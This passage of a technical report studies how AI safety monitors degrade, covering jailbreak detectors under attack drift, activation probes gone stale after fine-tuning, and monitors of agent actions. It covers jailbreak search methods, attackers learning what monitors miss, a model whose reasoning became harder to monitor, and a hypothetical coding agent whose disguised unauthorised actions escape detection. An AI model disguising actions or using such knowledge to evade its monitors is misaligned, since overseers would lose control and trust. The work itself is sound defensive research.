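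The success of retraining a detector on its own labels depended on how much data it was first trained on. When Piet and colleagues trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month, the version that labelled its own data could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, compared with 4.5% for a detector that was never retrained and 0.2% for one retrained on human labels. At 1%, the detector retrained weekly on its own labels did slightly worse than the one that was never retrained, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks instead of 2.0%.

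Retraining with less data or computing also worked less well. With a full month of initial data, the researchers kept only the half of the new prompts that the detector was least certain about. The miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 2.2%, about the same as with no retraining. When they retrained only the final layer of the model, using its own labels raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4%. A developer relying on this method should therefore check a random sample of the labels by hand, even if labelling everything by hand is too expensive.

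### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Retraining can't help with an attack that the detector has never recognised. Piet and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN and GCG, which use software to search for text that breaks a model's refusals. Neither method was in their dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. It therefore missed 86% to 90% of these attacks, compared with less than 1% of familiar jailbreaks.

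They also built a check that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It has four steps:

1. A moderation classifier looks for a harmful answer from the model. If there is none, the check ends.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful question that it accompanies.
3. The software combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model.
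4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the check classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

If the model answers a range of questions that it would normally refuse, the accompanying text is probably responsible. On the main dataset, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the check missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, but many of the missed attempts were harmless because the model had refused. The check was worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on unfamiliar ones, catching 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks.

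The check starts from the model's answer and then needs up to ten more answers, so it is too slow to block most attacks before the user sees the first one. It is more useful for finding new kinds of attack, which people can then label and add to the detector's training data.

### Limits of the 2023 data, and newer evidence

The jailbreaks in the dataset are old, and Piet and colleagues included only general-purpose, human-written prompts that work in a single message. Attacks spread over several messages may change at a different rate. They also assumed that the correct label of a prompt never changes, which excludes rule changes, and that attackers don't know about the detector. The last assumption probably makes the results too favourable, because attackers who can see which prompts are blocked have a reason to look for ones that aren't.

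Few newer studies use data with real dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, notes that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis and that splitting a single snapshot can't reveal drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested drift alarms on artificial shifts, mostly by sending classifiers harmful prompts after a harmless reference sample. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cites Piet and colleagues as evidence that detectors degrade over time.

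*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial monitor that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, it missed three new forms of jailbreak (requests rewritten in classical Chinese, role-play, and requests disguised as mathematical symbols) and three kinds of harmful content that its rules had not covered, including help with gambling. This shows that both new attacks and gaps in the rules can cause misses within three months. The researchers picked these six threats because the monitor missed them, so these cases can't be used to estimate an overall miss rate.

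### Malware classifiers

Malware researchers have longer records. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used a dataset of 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. It trained three published classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on those from 2015 and 2016. It measured performance by the F₁ score, which combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Published scores had been as high as 0.99, but the three classifiers averaged 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 over the 24 months.

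Much of the difference came from how researchers had split their data. When Pendlebury and colleagues mixed apps from all three years and split them at random, the first two classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. A random split puts close variants of the test samples into the training data, including some that did not yet exist when the classifier would have been deployed. The same happens if a developer randomly splits a set of jailbreaks with many versions of each prompt. To estimate performance after launch, the developer should train only on attacks from before a certain date and test on later ones.

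Pendlebury and colleagues also required harmless and malicious samples to come from the same period, since a classifier might otherwise learn to distinguish old apps from new ones. They also required a realistic proportion of malware in the test data, because the F₁ score depends on it. The chat monitor would have an F₁ score of about 0.04 on launch day, despite catching 98% of attacks, because nearly all its flags are false. For this reason, nobody can convert the malware F₁ scores into an expected miss rate for a safety monitor.

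Later work suggests that retraining helps, but less than one might hope from the jailbreak results. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of domain names that malware generates automatically. The detectors' miss rates rose sharply as the gap between the training and test years widened, and yearly retraining gave only short-lived improvements.

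Attackers who try to evade a classifier pose a different problem from drift. In *REPLICANT* (2026), malware classifiers that were never updated had a time-averaged F₁ score of 26.7 out of 100, and attackers with full knowledge of them succeeded 99.9% of the time. Active learning, in which people label selected new samples for retraining, raised the score to 49.8 but reduced the attackers' success rate only to 98.2%. Training on examples of evasion nearly eliminated successful attacks but raised the score only to 29.5. A method that combined the two raised the score to 49.0 and reduced the attackers' success rate to 0.6%. A low miss rate after weekly retraining on ordinary jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch attackers who study it.

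### Why learning makes the hazard rise

In the running example, the monitor has a constant hazard of total failure. A monitor can also fail because somebody finds an attack that it nearly always misses. Suppose attackers have a long list of tricks, exactly one of which works, and they try the tricks at a steady pace without repeating any. If trying the whole list would take 48 months, they will find the one that works after 24 months on average. The table compares this with a constant hazard that has the same average time to failure.

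| Month, if nobody has succeeded earlier | Chance of discovery with learning | Chance with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 13th | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 37th | 8.3% | 4.1% |

The hazard rises because each failed attempt shortens the list of attacks left to try. It would rise faster if more attackers joined in, or if partial successes showed them what to try next. It would stay constant if attackers kept no record of their attempts and often repeated old ones. A developer who assumes a constant hazard will overestimate the risk for the first two years and underestimate it after that.

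Data pooled from many monitors could show a falling hazard even while the hazard rises for each monitor, because attackers break the weak ones early and the survivors are mostly strong. Differences in strength can be large. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can use it without repeating the search. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, expert testers needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, but over 7 hours to defeat another's, which required a new attack. The systems also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of shared knowledge.

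For the chat service, suppose the monitor misses 90% of demands that use the new attack and still misses 2% of the rest. If 5% of demands use the attack, the overall miss rate is 6.4%, or 38 missed demands a month. If the attack spreads to 25% of demands, the miss rate is 24%, or 144 a month. Blocking this attack would bring the miss rate back to about 2%, but would not be a renewal, because the attackers can start their next search from what they have already learned.

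## Estimating the loss when the monitored model changes

A monitor can lose accuracy when the developer updates the model it monitors, even if users and attackers behave as they did at launch. An update can shift the internal signal that a probe reads, so that the probe scores the same attack differently. This shift affects only monitors that read activations. An update can also reduce the model's errors but change their mix, so that the monitor misses a larger share of them. This can affect any monitor that checks what the model does.

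### How an update moves the signal

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This measures how far a prompt's activations lie along one direction, chosen to separate attacks from harmless prompts. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the activations, so the direction that best separates the two groups may then differ from the one the probe uses.

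Suppose the chat monitor is a linear probe. On the bell-curve model used earlier, the average attack scores 5.14 standard deviations above the average harmless message, and the threshold is 3.09 above the harmless average. If an update rotates the separating direction by 30 degrees and changes nothing else, the old probe measures only cos 30° = 87% of the gap, or 4.45. The miss rate rises from 2% to 8.6%, so the probe misses 52 demands a month instead of 12. The false alarm rate stays at 0.1%. A new probe trained on the updated model would bring the miss rate back to 2%, because the attacks are still as far from the harmless messages as before.

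### Which updates make a probe stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four tasks were to recognise harmful prompts, prompts containing personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording. Duan calls the last task refusal-compliance. The high-stakes prompts were synthetic.

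Duan then left the probes unchanged and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Three were fine-tunes with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. These fine-tunes covered general instruction-following, safe refusals, and the removal of personal information. Three more merged those added weights into the model. The twelfth, QLoRA, applied the safety fine-tuning to a quantized model.

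A cell is one combination of a model, a task, an update, one of six layers and one of five probe-training runs. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. The others needed quantized versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful prompt, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large loss and called a probe an operational failure if its AUC ended below 0.70. Only probes that started at 0.75 or higher were eligible.

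| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large loss | Operational failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

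The task mattered nearly as much as the update. Large losses occurred in 57% of cells for the privacy probes, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantization cells, which make up a third of the total but had only 16 large losses. For fine-tuning alone, the rate must therefore be between 82% and 86% for the privacy probes, and between 8% and 12% for the refusal probes. Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile partly because they pick up fine details of the text, and partly because two of the updates retrained how the model handles personal information. But safety fine-tuning did little harm to the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe that detects it.

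In most cases the signal was still present but had moved. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy.

The study is a single-author preprint on models far smaller than those the largest developers deploy, and its 1,680 fine-tuning cells overstate the evidence. They come from only 32 combinations of model, task and fine-tuning run. Duan measured each combination at six layers with five overlapping training samples, and most appear twice, once with the added weights separate and once with them merged. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats all these cells as independent and is therefore too narrow. Other tasks or models could easily give a rate outside it.

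### From AUC to missed demands

A small change in AUC can mean a large change in the miss rate when the threshold is strict. The table applies the bell-curve model to the chat monitor, assuming the developer resets the threshold after the update to keep false alarms at 0.1%.

| AUC | Miss rate | Missed demands a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 (launch) | 2% | 12 |
| 0.999 | 10% | 60 |
| 0.99 | 42% | 253 |
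| 0.95 | 78% | 467 |

A loss far smaller than Duan's limit of 0.05 would therefore ruin this monitor. In Duan's own results for the harmful-prompt probes, the median AUC loss over all updates was only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The second figure is rough because each test set had about 150 harmless prompts, so one or two of them determined the threshold.

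Subtracting a published loss from a monitor's own AUC is an unreliable way to estimate its new miss rate. For the chat monitor, subtracting 0.024 gives a miss rate of 62%. If the update instead shrinks the gap between attacks and harmless messages by about 12%, the same proportion as in Duan's probes, the miss rate is 7%. The second estimate is more plausible because it follows from how a rotation works, but the difference between the two is a good reason to measure the miss rate directly.

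### Conflicting evidence on fine-tuning

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeats part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It uses the refusal-compliance prompts, which had given Duan the most stable probes. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of refusals lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. Quantization lowered it by up to 0.04 on the smaller model and almost nothing on the larger. These results confirm that fine-tuning does more damage than quantization, but contradict the finding that refusal probes are safe. They also show no consistent difference between QLoRA and LoRA. Duan's higher rate for QLoRA could have another cause, because the QLoRA update used only the safety data, while the LoRA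 figure averages over three kinds of training.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that probes for protecting private information largely kept their accuracy after quantization, but that probes at most layers lost accuracy when moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. It recommends retraining the probes after fine-tuning, since training them takes little compute.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to two successors of each: an instruction-tuned chat model, and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with a stronger reasoning model. That fine-tuning is a much larger change than a small LoRA fine-tune. The separating direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the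 type of prompts used for training.

Part of the explanation is that movement at right angles to a probe's direction doesn't affect its score. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation a new probe could achieve, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos's probes also started with an AUC of only 0.88 to 0.93, where a modest loss of separation has little effect on AUC. If the chat monitor kept 88% to 98% of its separation, its miss rate would be between 2.6% and 7.5%. Tsatsos's result is therefore encouraging for an auditor who needs a rough ranking of prompts, but not enough for a developer who relies on a strict threshold.

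### Resetting the threshold

If an update raises or lowers every score by the same amount, the error rates at a fixed threshold change but the AUC doesn't, because it compares scores from the same model. Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. At the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

If an update lowers all the chat monitor's scores by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the miss rate rises to 6.0% and false flags fall from 1,000 a day to about 165. That drop in false flags is a warning sign, though the developer may welcome it. Resetting the threshold restores both original rates, but it can't undo a rotation.

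Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes now used on user-facing Gemini models, choose the threshold on validation data and weight a false alarm on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The validation scores come from one version of the model, so a developer who uses this method should choose the threshold again after each update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes two ways to do this without newly labelled attacks. The developer can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold for the desired false alarm rate, or keep flagging the same fraction of unlabelled traffic, such as the highest-scoring 0.1%.

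Stored prompts are a target for attackers. If somebody slipped 100 attacks into the chat service's 100,000 stored "harmless" messages, the attacks would make up most of the messages above the new threshold. The threshold would rise, bringing the miss rate to about 8%.

### Predicting and repairing stale probes

Testing every probe after every update takes a lot of work, so Duan tried to predict which ones would fail. The predictors used only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan compared the predicted ranking of losses with the actual one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The alternative to these predictors was a lookup table of average losses in similar cells.

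| Left out when training the predictor | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the standard for success, and the predictor reached it in every row except the last, which is the one that matters to a developer whose model Duan didn't test. The lookup tables also do well enough that simple rules, such as checking privacy probes first after any fine-tuning, would provide much of the benefit. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the cells, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than the alternatives. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first and warns against using it in place of a test.

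The developer can repair the old probe without labels. They run the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, record both sets of activations, and fit a linear map that approximates the old activations from the new ones. They then give the map's output to the old probe. Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it worked in all 111 that needed repair. The average AUC of the privacy probes had fallen from 0.855 by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, which suggests that the real map captured how the activations had moved.

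A probe counted as "repaired" if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or returned to above 0.70, which is a generous definition. For example, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and came back to 0.90 would count. The average results are much better than this minimum, but they measure AUC, not the miss rate at a strict threshold. The method also requires the old model, or at least its stored activations, so a developer needs to save these before the update.

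Bakker and Louizos tried to prevent this loss with an anchored probe, which represents each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts. After fine-tuning, the version that combines several layers lost at most 0.04 AUC on the smaller Qwen model and 0.01 on the larger. Anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model, so anchoring isn't enough by itself.

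### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

A monitor that doesn't read activations can also lose accuracy when the model improves. Safety engineers would like to measure a monitor's detection rate once and then reuse it for every version of the system:

accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × miss rate of the monitor.

This is correct only if both numbers come from the same version of the monitored model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated city to test what happens when the versions differ. A neural network drove the car, and the monitor, a conventional program with a laser distance sensor, braked when it detected an imminent collision. The researchers saved five versions of the driving network during training and kept the monitor unchanged.

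The researchers built 2,400 scenarios by combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each network first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash, so they could identify exactly which crashes it would have prevented.

The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, the two that drove best on their own. Crash rates are per kilometre.

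| Traffic | Crashes without monitor | Monitor's miss rate | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles on the road, the fifth version without the monitor crashed 26% less often than the second. But the monitor missed 1.6 times as large a share of the fifth version's crashes, so with the monitor the fifth version crashed 18% more often (0.74 × 1.6 = 1.18). An engineer who assumed an unchanged detection rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels of traffic, a 31% improvement. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

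Training helped overall. The fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first at every level of traffic, and the monitor reduced crashes for every version.

Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect can happen but doesn't show how common it is in real systems. They could count so many crashes because their car was unrealistically unsafe. Their set-up allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but not to cause them, for instance by braking in front of another car. They also suggest repeating the training, because five snapshots from one training process aren't enough to estimate how often a monitor loses accuracy in this way.

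An invented example shows how the effect could arise with an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 unauthorised actions a month. Ninety are obvious, and the monitor misses 5% of them. Ten are disguised, and it misses 60% of those. The monitor therefore misses 10.5 actions, a miss rate of 10.5%. Further training then cuts the obvious actions from 90 to nine but leaves the disguised ones unchanged. The monitor now misses about 6.5 of 19 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 34%. The service is safer because the monitor misses fewer actions than before, but a developer who still assumed a 10.5% miss rate would expect it to miss only two.

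An update can increase the number of errors that get through only by adding errors that the monitor is bad at catching, as must have happened with the fifth driving network. If the disguised actions in the example rose from 10 to 18, the monitor would miss about 11 actions a month, more than before the training.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

An update can also change how much a model reveals in its written reasoning, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability substantial. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

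In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both the amount of misbehaviour and the detection rate, so Astra could have misbehaved half as much, or the same amount with the monitor catching half as much of it. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. To estimate how much, testers would need to find the misbehaviour in a sample of sessions without relying on the monitor.

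### What to re-measure after an update

The evidence supports different checks for different updates and monitors.

| Update | Probe | Monitor of answers, reasoning or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Threshold on stored harmless prompts, miss rate on a sample of stored attacks | Miss rate on a small sample of new sessions |
| Fine-tuning or distillation | Threshold and miss rate on the full set of stored attacks, then realignment or retraining if the miss rate has risen | Rate of dangerous errors and miss rate, both on new sessions |
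| Replacement by an independently trained model | New probe and a full launch test | Full launch test with the new model |

The last row is strict because different models arrange their activations differently. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between a Llama and a Mistral model with activations of the same size, the probes did no better than chance. Anchored probes transferred far better, but on one safety dataset their average AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for anchored probes trained on the target model.

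A classifier that reads only the user's message gives a message the same score after any update to the model. Its developer should still review the labels, because a request that was harmless when sent to the old model can be dangerous when sent to a more capable one.

For probes that read the user's prompt, the developer can test the monitor on the same attacks before and after the model is updated, which reveals smaller changes than two separate samples would. Suppose the monitor misses 20 of 1,000 attacks before the update and 35 after it. If the update made no difference, separate samples would show a rise at least this large about 2% of the time. With the same attacks, the developer may see that 15 were missed both times, 5 only before the update and 20 only after it. A split of 20 to 5 or worse in that direction would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. This comparison requires keeping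 the result for each attack as well as the total.

A monitor of answers or actions can't reuse old transcripts in this way, because the updated model would have behaved differently. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers should reassess the whole system whenever the learning component changes, and acknowledge that this is much more work than testing the parts separately. The work also grows as the model improves. In the coding example, the training cut unauthorised actions from 100 to 19 a month, so testers need about five times as many sessions to collect the same number of demands. They could save time by provoking errors, but the monitor's miss rate on provoked errors may differ from its miss rate on errors the model makes by itself.

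## Choosing a model of failure over time

Testing a monitor at launch and after each update measures its miss rate only on those dates. To estimate the risk between tests, or for the next quarter, a developer has to make an assumption about how failures arise over time. The table compares five models, which describe different kinds of failure, so one monitor may need several.

| Model | Failure it describes | Data it needs |
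|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Total failure from many unrelated causes | Number of failures, total months in service |
| Weibull hazard | Total failure that becomes more or less likely with age | Age of each monitor when it failed, and current age of those still working |
| Growing miss rate | Gradual loss of accuracy | Miss rate on at least three dates, measured in the same way |
| Failure triggered by updates | Sudden loss when the model or software changes | Each monitor's results before and after each update |
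| Recurrent events with a changing rate | Repeated failures with a repair after each | Date of every failure and repair, and the number of demands in each period |

### Rising and falling hazards

The Weibull model adds one parameter to the constant-hazard model. Its survival function is

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ),

where η sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is (k/η)(t/η)ᵏ⁻¹, which is constant if k = 1, rises with age if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. The next table shows three monitors that all last 24 months on average.

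| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing in month 1 | 25% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of failing in month 13, if still working | 4.0% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Chance of failing in month 37, if still working | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| Chance of surviving 12 months | 37% | 61% | 82% |

A developer who knows only that monitors last 24 months on average can't tell whether a new one has a 37% or an 82% chance of lasting a year. The chance depends on whether the hazard falls or rises over time, and either is plausible. Mistakes in connecting a monitor to the service tend to show up early, which gives a falling hazard, while attackers who learn from failed attempts produce a rising one.

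Estimating k precisely takes many failures. If every monitor in the sample has failed, the standard error of k is about 0.78k/√n, where n is the number of failures. With ten failures and an estimate of k = 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the developer can't tell whether the hazard is rising or falling. With 100 failures, the interval narrows to 0.86 to 1.17. Even if only ten monitors like the one in the running example started together, the last would take almost six years to fail on average.

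### Software ageing

A program that runs for weeks can accumulate damage, such as memory that it never releases or files that it leaves locked. Engineers call this software ageing, although the code itself doesn't wear out. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) described how to remedy it by stopping the program in an orderly way, preferably when it is least busy, and restarting it at once from a clean internal state. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that the failure rate settles at a constant if the program leaks no resources, and rises as leaks accumulate. Planned restarts therefore reduce failures only if leaks have accumulated. In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, Dohi derives the restart schedule with the lowest expected cost.

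Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for ageing in the kind of server that would run a reviewing model. They ran six configurations for 36 hours each, most of them under heavy load, and found memory leaks in all of them. In the three main configurations, memory leaked at 1.8, 31 and 157 KB an hour. Response times and error rates barely changed, so an operator watching only those would have missed the leaks.

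Their analysis corrects for the correlation between successive readings, which arises in any monitoring record. Memory use has a correlation of about 0.99 with its value five seconds earlier. At that level, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimated trend by 199, so 36 hours of readings at five-second intervals, about 26,000 in all, would carry roughly as much information as 130 independent ones.

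The leaks are too small to matter within a month. If a server had 1 GB of spare memory, the fastest leak would fill it in about nine months. The 95% interval for that leak gives a range of six months to three and a half years. These estimates assume the leak continues at the same speed, which nobody can know from 36 hours of data. If it does, the hazard is almost zero for months and then very high, so a constant rate describes it badly.

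Running out of memory becomes a hidden failure only if the service lets messages through when the monitor returns no score. If messages wait for a score instead, users notice the delay at once. A restart frees the server's memory but doesn't lower a miss rate that has risen because of new attacks.

### Extrapolating a growing miss rate

A developer modelling gradual loss has to choose a curve for the miss rate over time. The frozen jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues studied went from a miss rate of 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. A straight line, an exponential, and the bell-curve model with attack scores that fall by the same amount each month can all be fitted through those two points.

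| Month | Straight line | Exponential | Bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4.5 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 7.3% | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| 18 | 10.8% | over 100% | 38% |

Three months after the last measurement, the exponential gives more than twice the miss rate of the straight line. On a service with 600 demands a month, that means 100 missed demands a month instead of 44. The exponential passes 100% in month 17, so it can't hold for long. The straight line also passes 100%, but not for 14 years.

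Two points can't show which curve is right. A third test halfway through, with 1,000 independent attacks, should find about 29 misses if the growth is linear and 10 if it is exponential, which is a clear difference. Distinguishing the exponential from the bell-curve model at that stage would take well over 10,000 attacks. Waiting until month 12 and testing again would take far fewer attacks.

The exponential is also sensitive to the starting value, which is based on about one miss. If the starting value is set at its 95% upper bound of 1.3%, the exponential reaches 8.9% at month 12 and the straight line reaches 6.9%. The forecast of 16.6% therefore depends heavily on how many attacks the detector happened to miss in its first month. A developer with only two measurements should report the whole range of forecasts and avoid forecasting far beyond the second measurement.

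### Failures triggered by updates

If updates cause most failures, the number of updates is a better measure of age than the number of months. Suppose each update has a 40% chance of making a probe stale, close to the rate of large losses that Duan found after LoRA fine-tuning, and the developer updates the model every four months. The chance of failure is then zero for three months and 40% in the fourth, whereas a constant hazard with the same average would make it 12% every month.

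The forecast over several updates depends on whether the same monitors fail each time. If every monitor has an independent 40% chance of failing at each update, 0.6³ = 22% of monitors survive three updates. If the same 40% fail at every update, 60% survive all three. An intermediate possibility is that half the monitors might have a 75% chance of failing at each update and half a 5% chance, which still averages 40%, and 44% survive three updates. Duan's privacy probes lost accuracy far more often than the refusal probes, which suggests that real monitors also differ in how likely they are to fail.

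Recording which monitors fail at each update, not just how many, can quickly show whether failures are independent or concentrated in the same monitors. Suppose four of ten monitors fail at the first update. If failures are independent, each of the other six has a 40% chance of failing at the second, so the chance that all six survive is only 4.7%. If all six do survive, the developer has good reason to think that failures are concentrated in the first four, and should redesign those monitors.

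### How mixed populations mislead

Differences between monitors can also make a hazard appear to fall with age. Suppose each monitor in a large group has a constant hazard, which is 20% a month for half of them and 1% a month for the other half, and the developer doesn't know which are which.

| Age in months | Weak monitors among the survivors | Hazard of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
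| 6 | 24% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 9% | 2.8% |
| 24 | 1% | 1.2% |

The group's hazard falls by almost three-quarters in a year although no monitor improves, because the weak ones fail first. (These are continuous rates. With a 20% and a 1% chance of failure in each whole month, the figure after a year is 2.4%.)

A Weibull model fitted to these failures would have k below 1, which means that the hazard falls over time. It falls because the monitors that survive are less likely to be weak ones, not because individual monitors become safer. A weak monitor that has survived for six months still has a hazard of 20%. A developer who saw the value of k might conclude that monitors become safer as they age, and this could lead them to leave a new monitor unsupervised after its first few months without a failure.

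A larger sample of first failures doesn't help distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from a mix of tasks with different constant hazards. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a classical result that every Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of constant hazards. In one of the paper's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted k was 0.53.

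Repeated failures of the same monitor help distinguish a mix of weak and strong monitors from identical monitors whose hazard falls with age, because a weak monitor stays weak after a repair. In the example, 9.6% of new monitors fail in their first month. Of these, 95% are weak, so if the developer restores them all to new condition, 17.2% fail again within a month. If all monitors were identical, only 9.6% of the restored ones would fail again in that time, the same share as for new monitors.

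The same problem is behind a dispute about AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant hazard for each minute that a human would need for the task. He withdrew this in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst fitted Weibull curves and found k clustered around 0.6. Zhao's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success falls geometrically with task length, as a constant hazard would predict. It argues that the Weibull fits can't show a falling hazard, because longer tasks also differ in difficulty, and uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two effects. Those runs gave no evidence of a falling hazard, and for five leading models they pointed to a rising one, under assumptions that the data can't verify. Time in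 this dispute means the human working time that a task requires, so the results have no bearing on whether a monitor becomes less reliable over months of deployment.

### Repeated failures with a changing rate

Weibull and constant-hazard models describe the time to one failure. A monitor in service instead produces a series of events, such as missed attacks that somebody later confirms, and the developer repairs it along the way. The usual model for such a series is a non-homogeneous Poisson process. Its rate λ(t) can change with time, and the expected number of events in a period is the area under λ(t) multiplied by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use, which for a monitor is the number of demands.

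In a reliability growth model, the failure rate λ(t) falls as engineers fix faults. They first find the faults that cause the most failures, so later fixes lower the rate by less. In the Musa–Okumoto model, λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + bt), where λ₀ is the starting rate and b sets how quickly it falls. If the chat monitor starts with 12 missed demands a month and repairs halve the rate in six months, then λ(t) = 12/(1 + t/6), with t in months. After a year the rate is 4 a month, and the expected total for the year is 79 missed demands, compared with 144 at a constant rate.

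Two other growth models, the Gompertz and a version of the Weibull, cap the total number of events, however long the system runs. A cap makes sense for a program with a fixed number of bugs, but it is hard to defend for a monitor whose attackers keep inventing new methods, because it implies that the monitor will eventually stop missing attacks. Even the Musa–Okumoto model assumes that the rate of events only falls, so new attacks can make it wrong within months.

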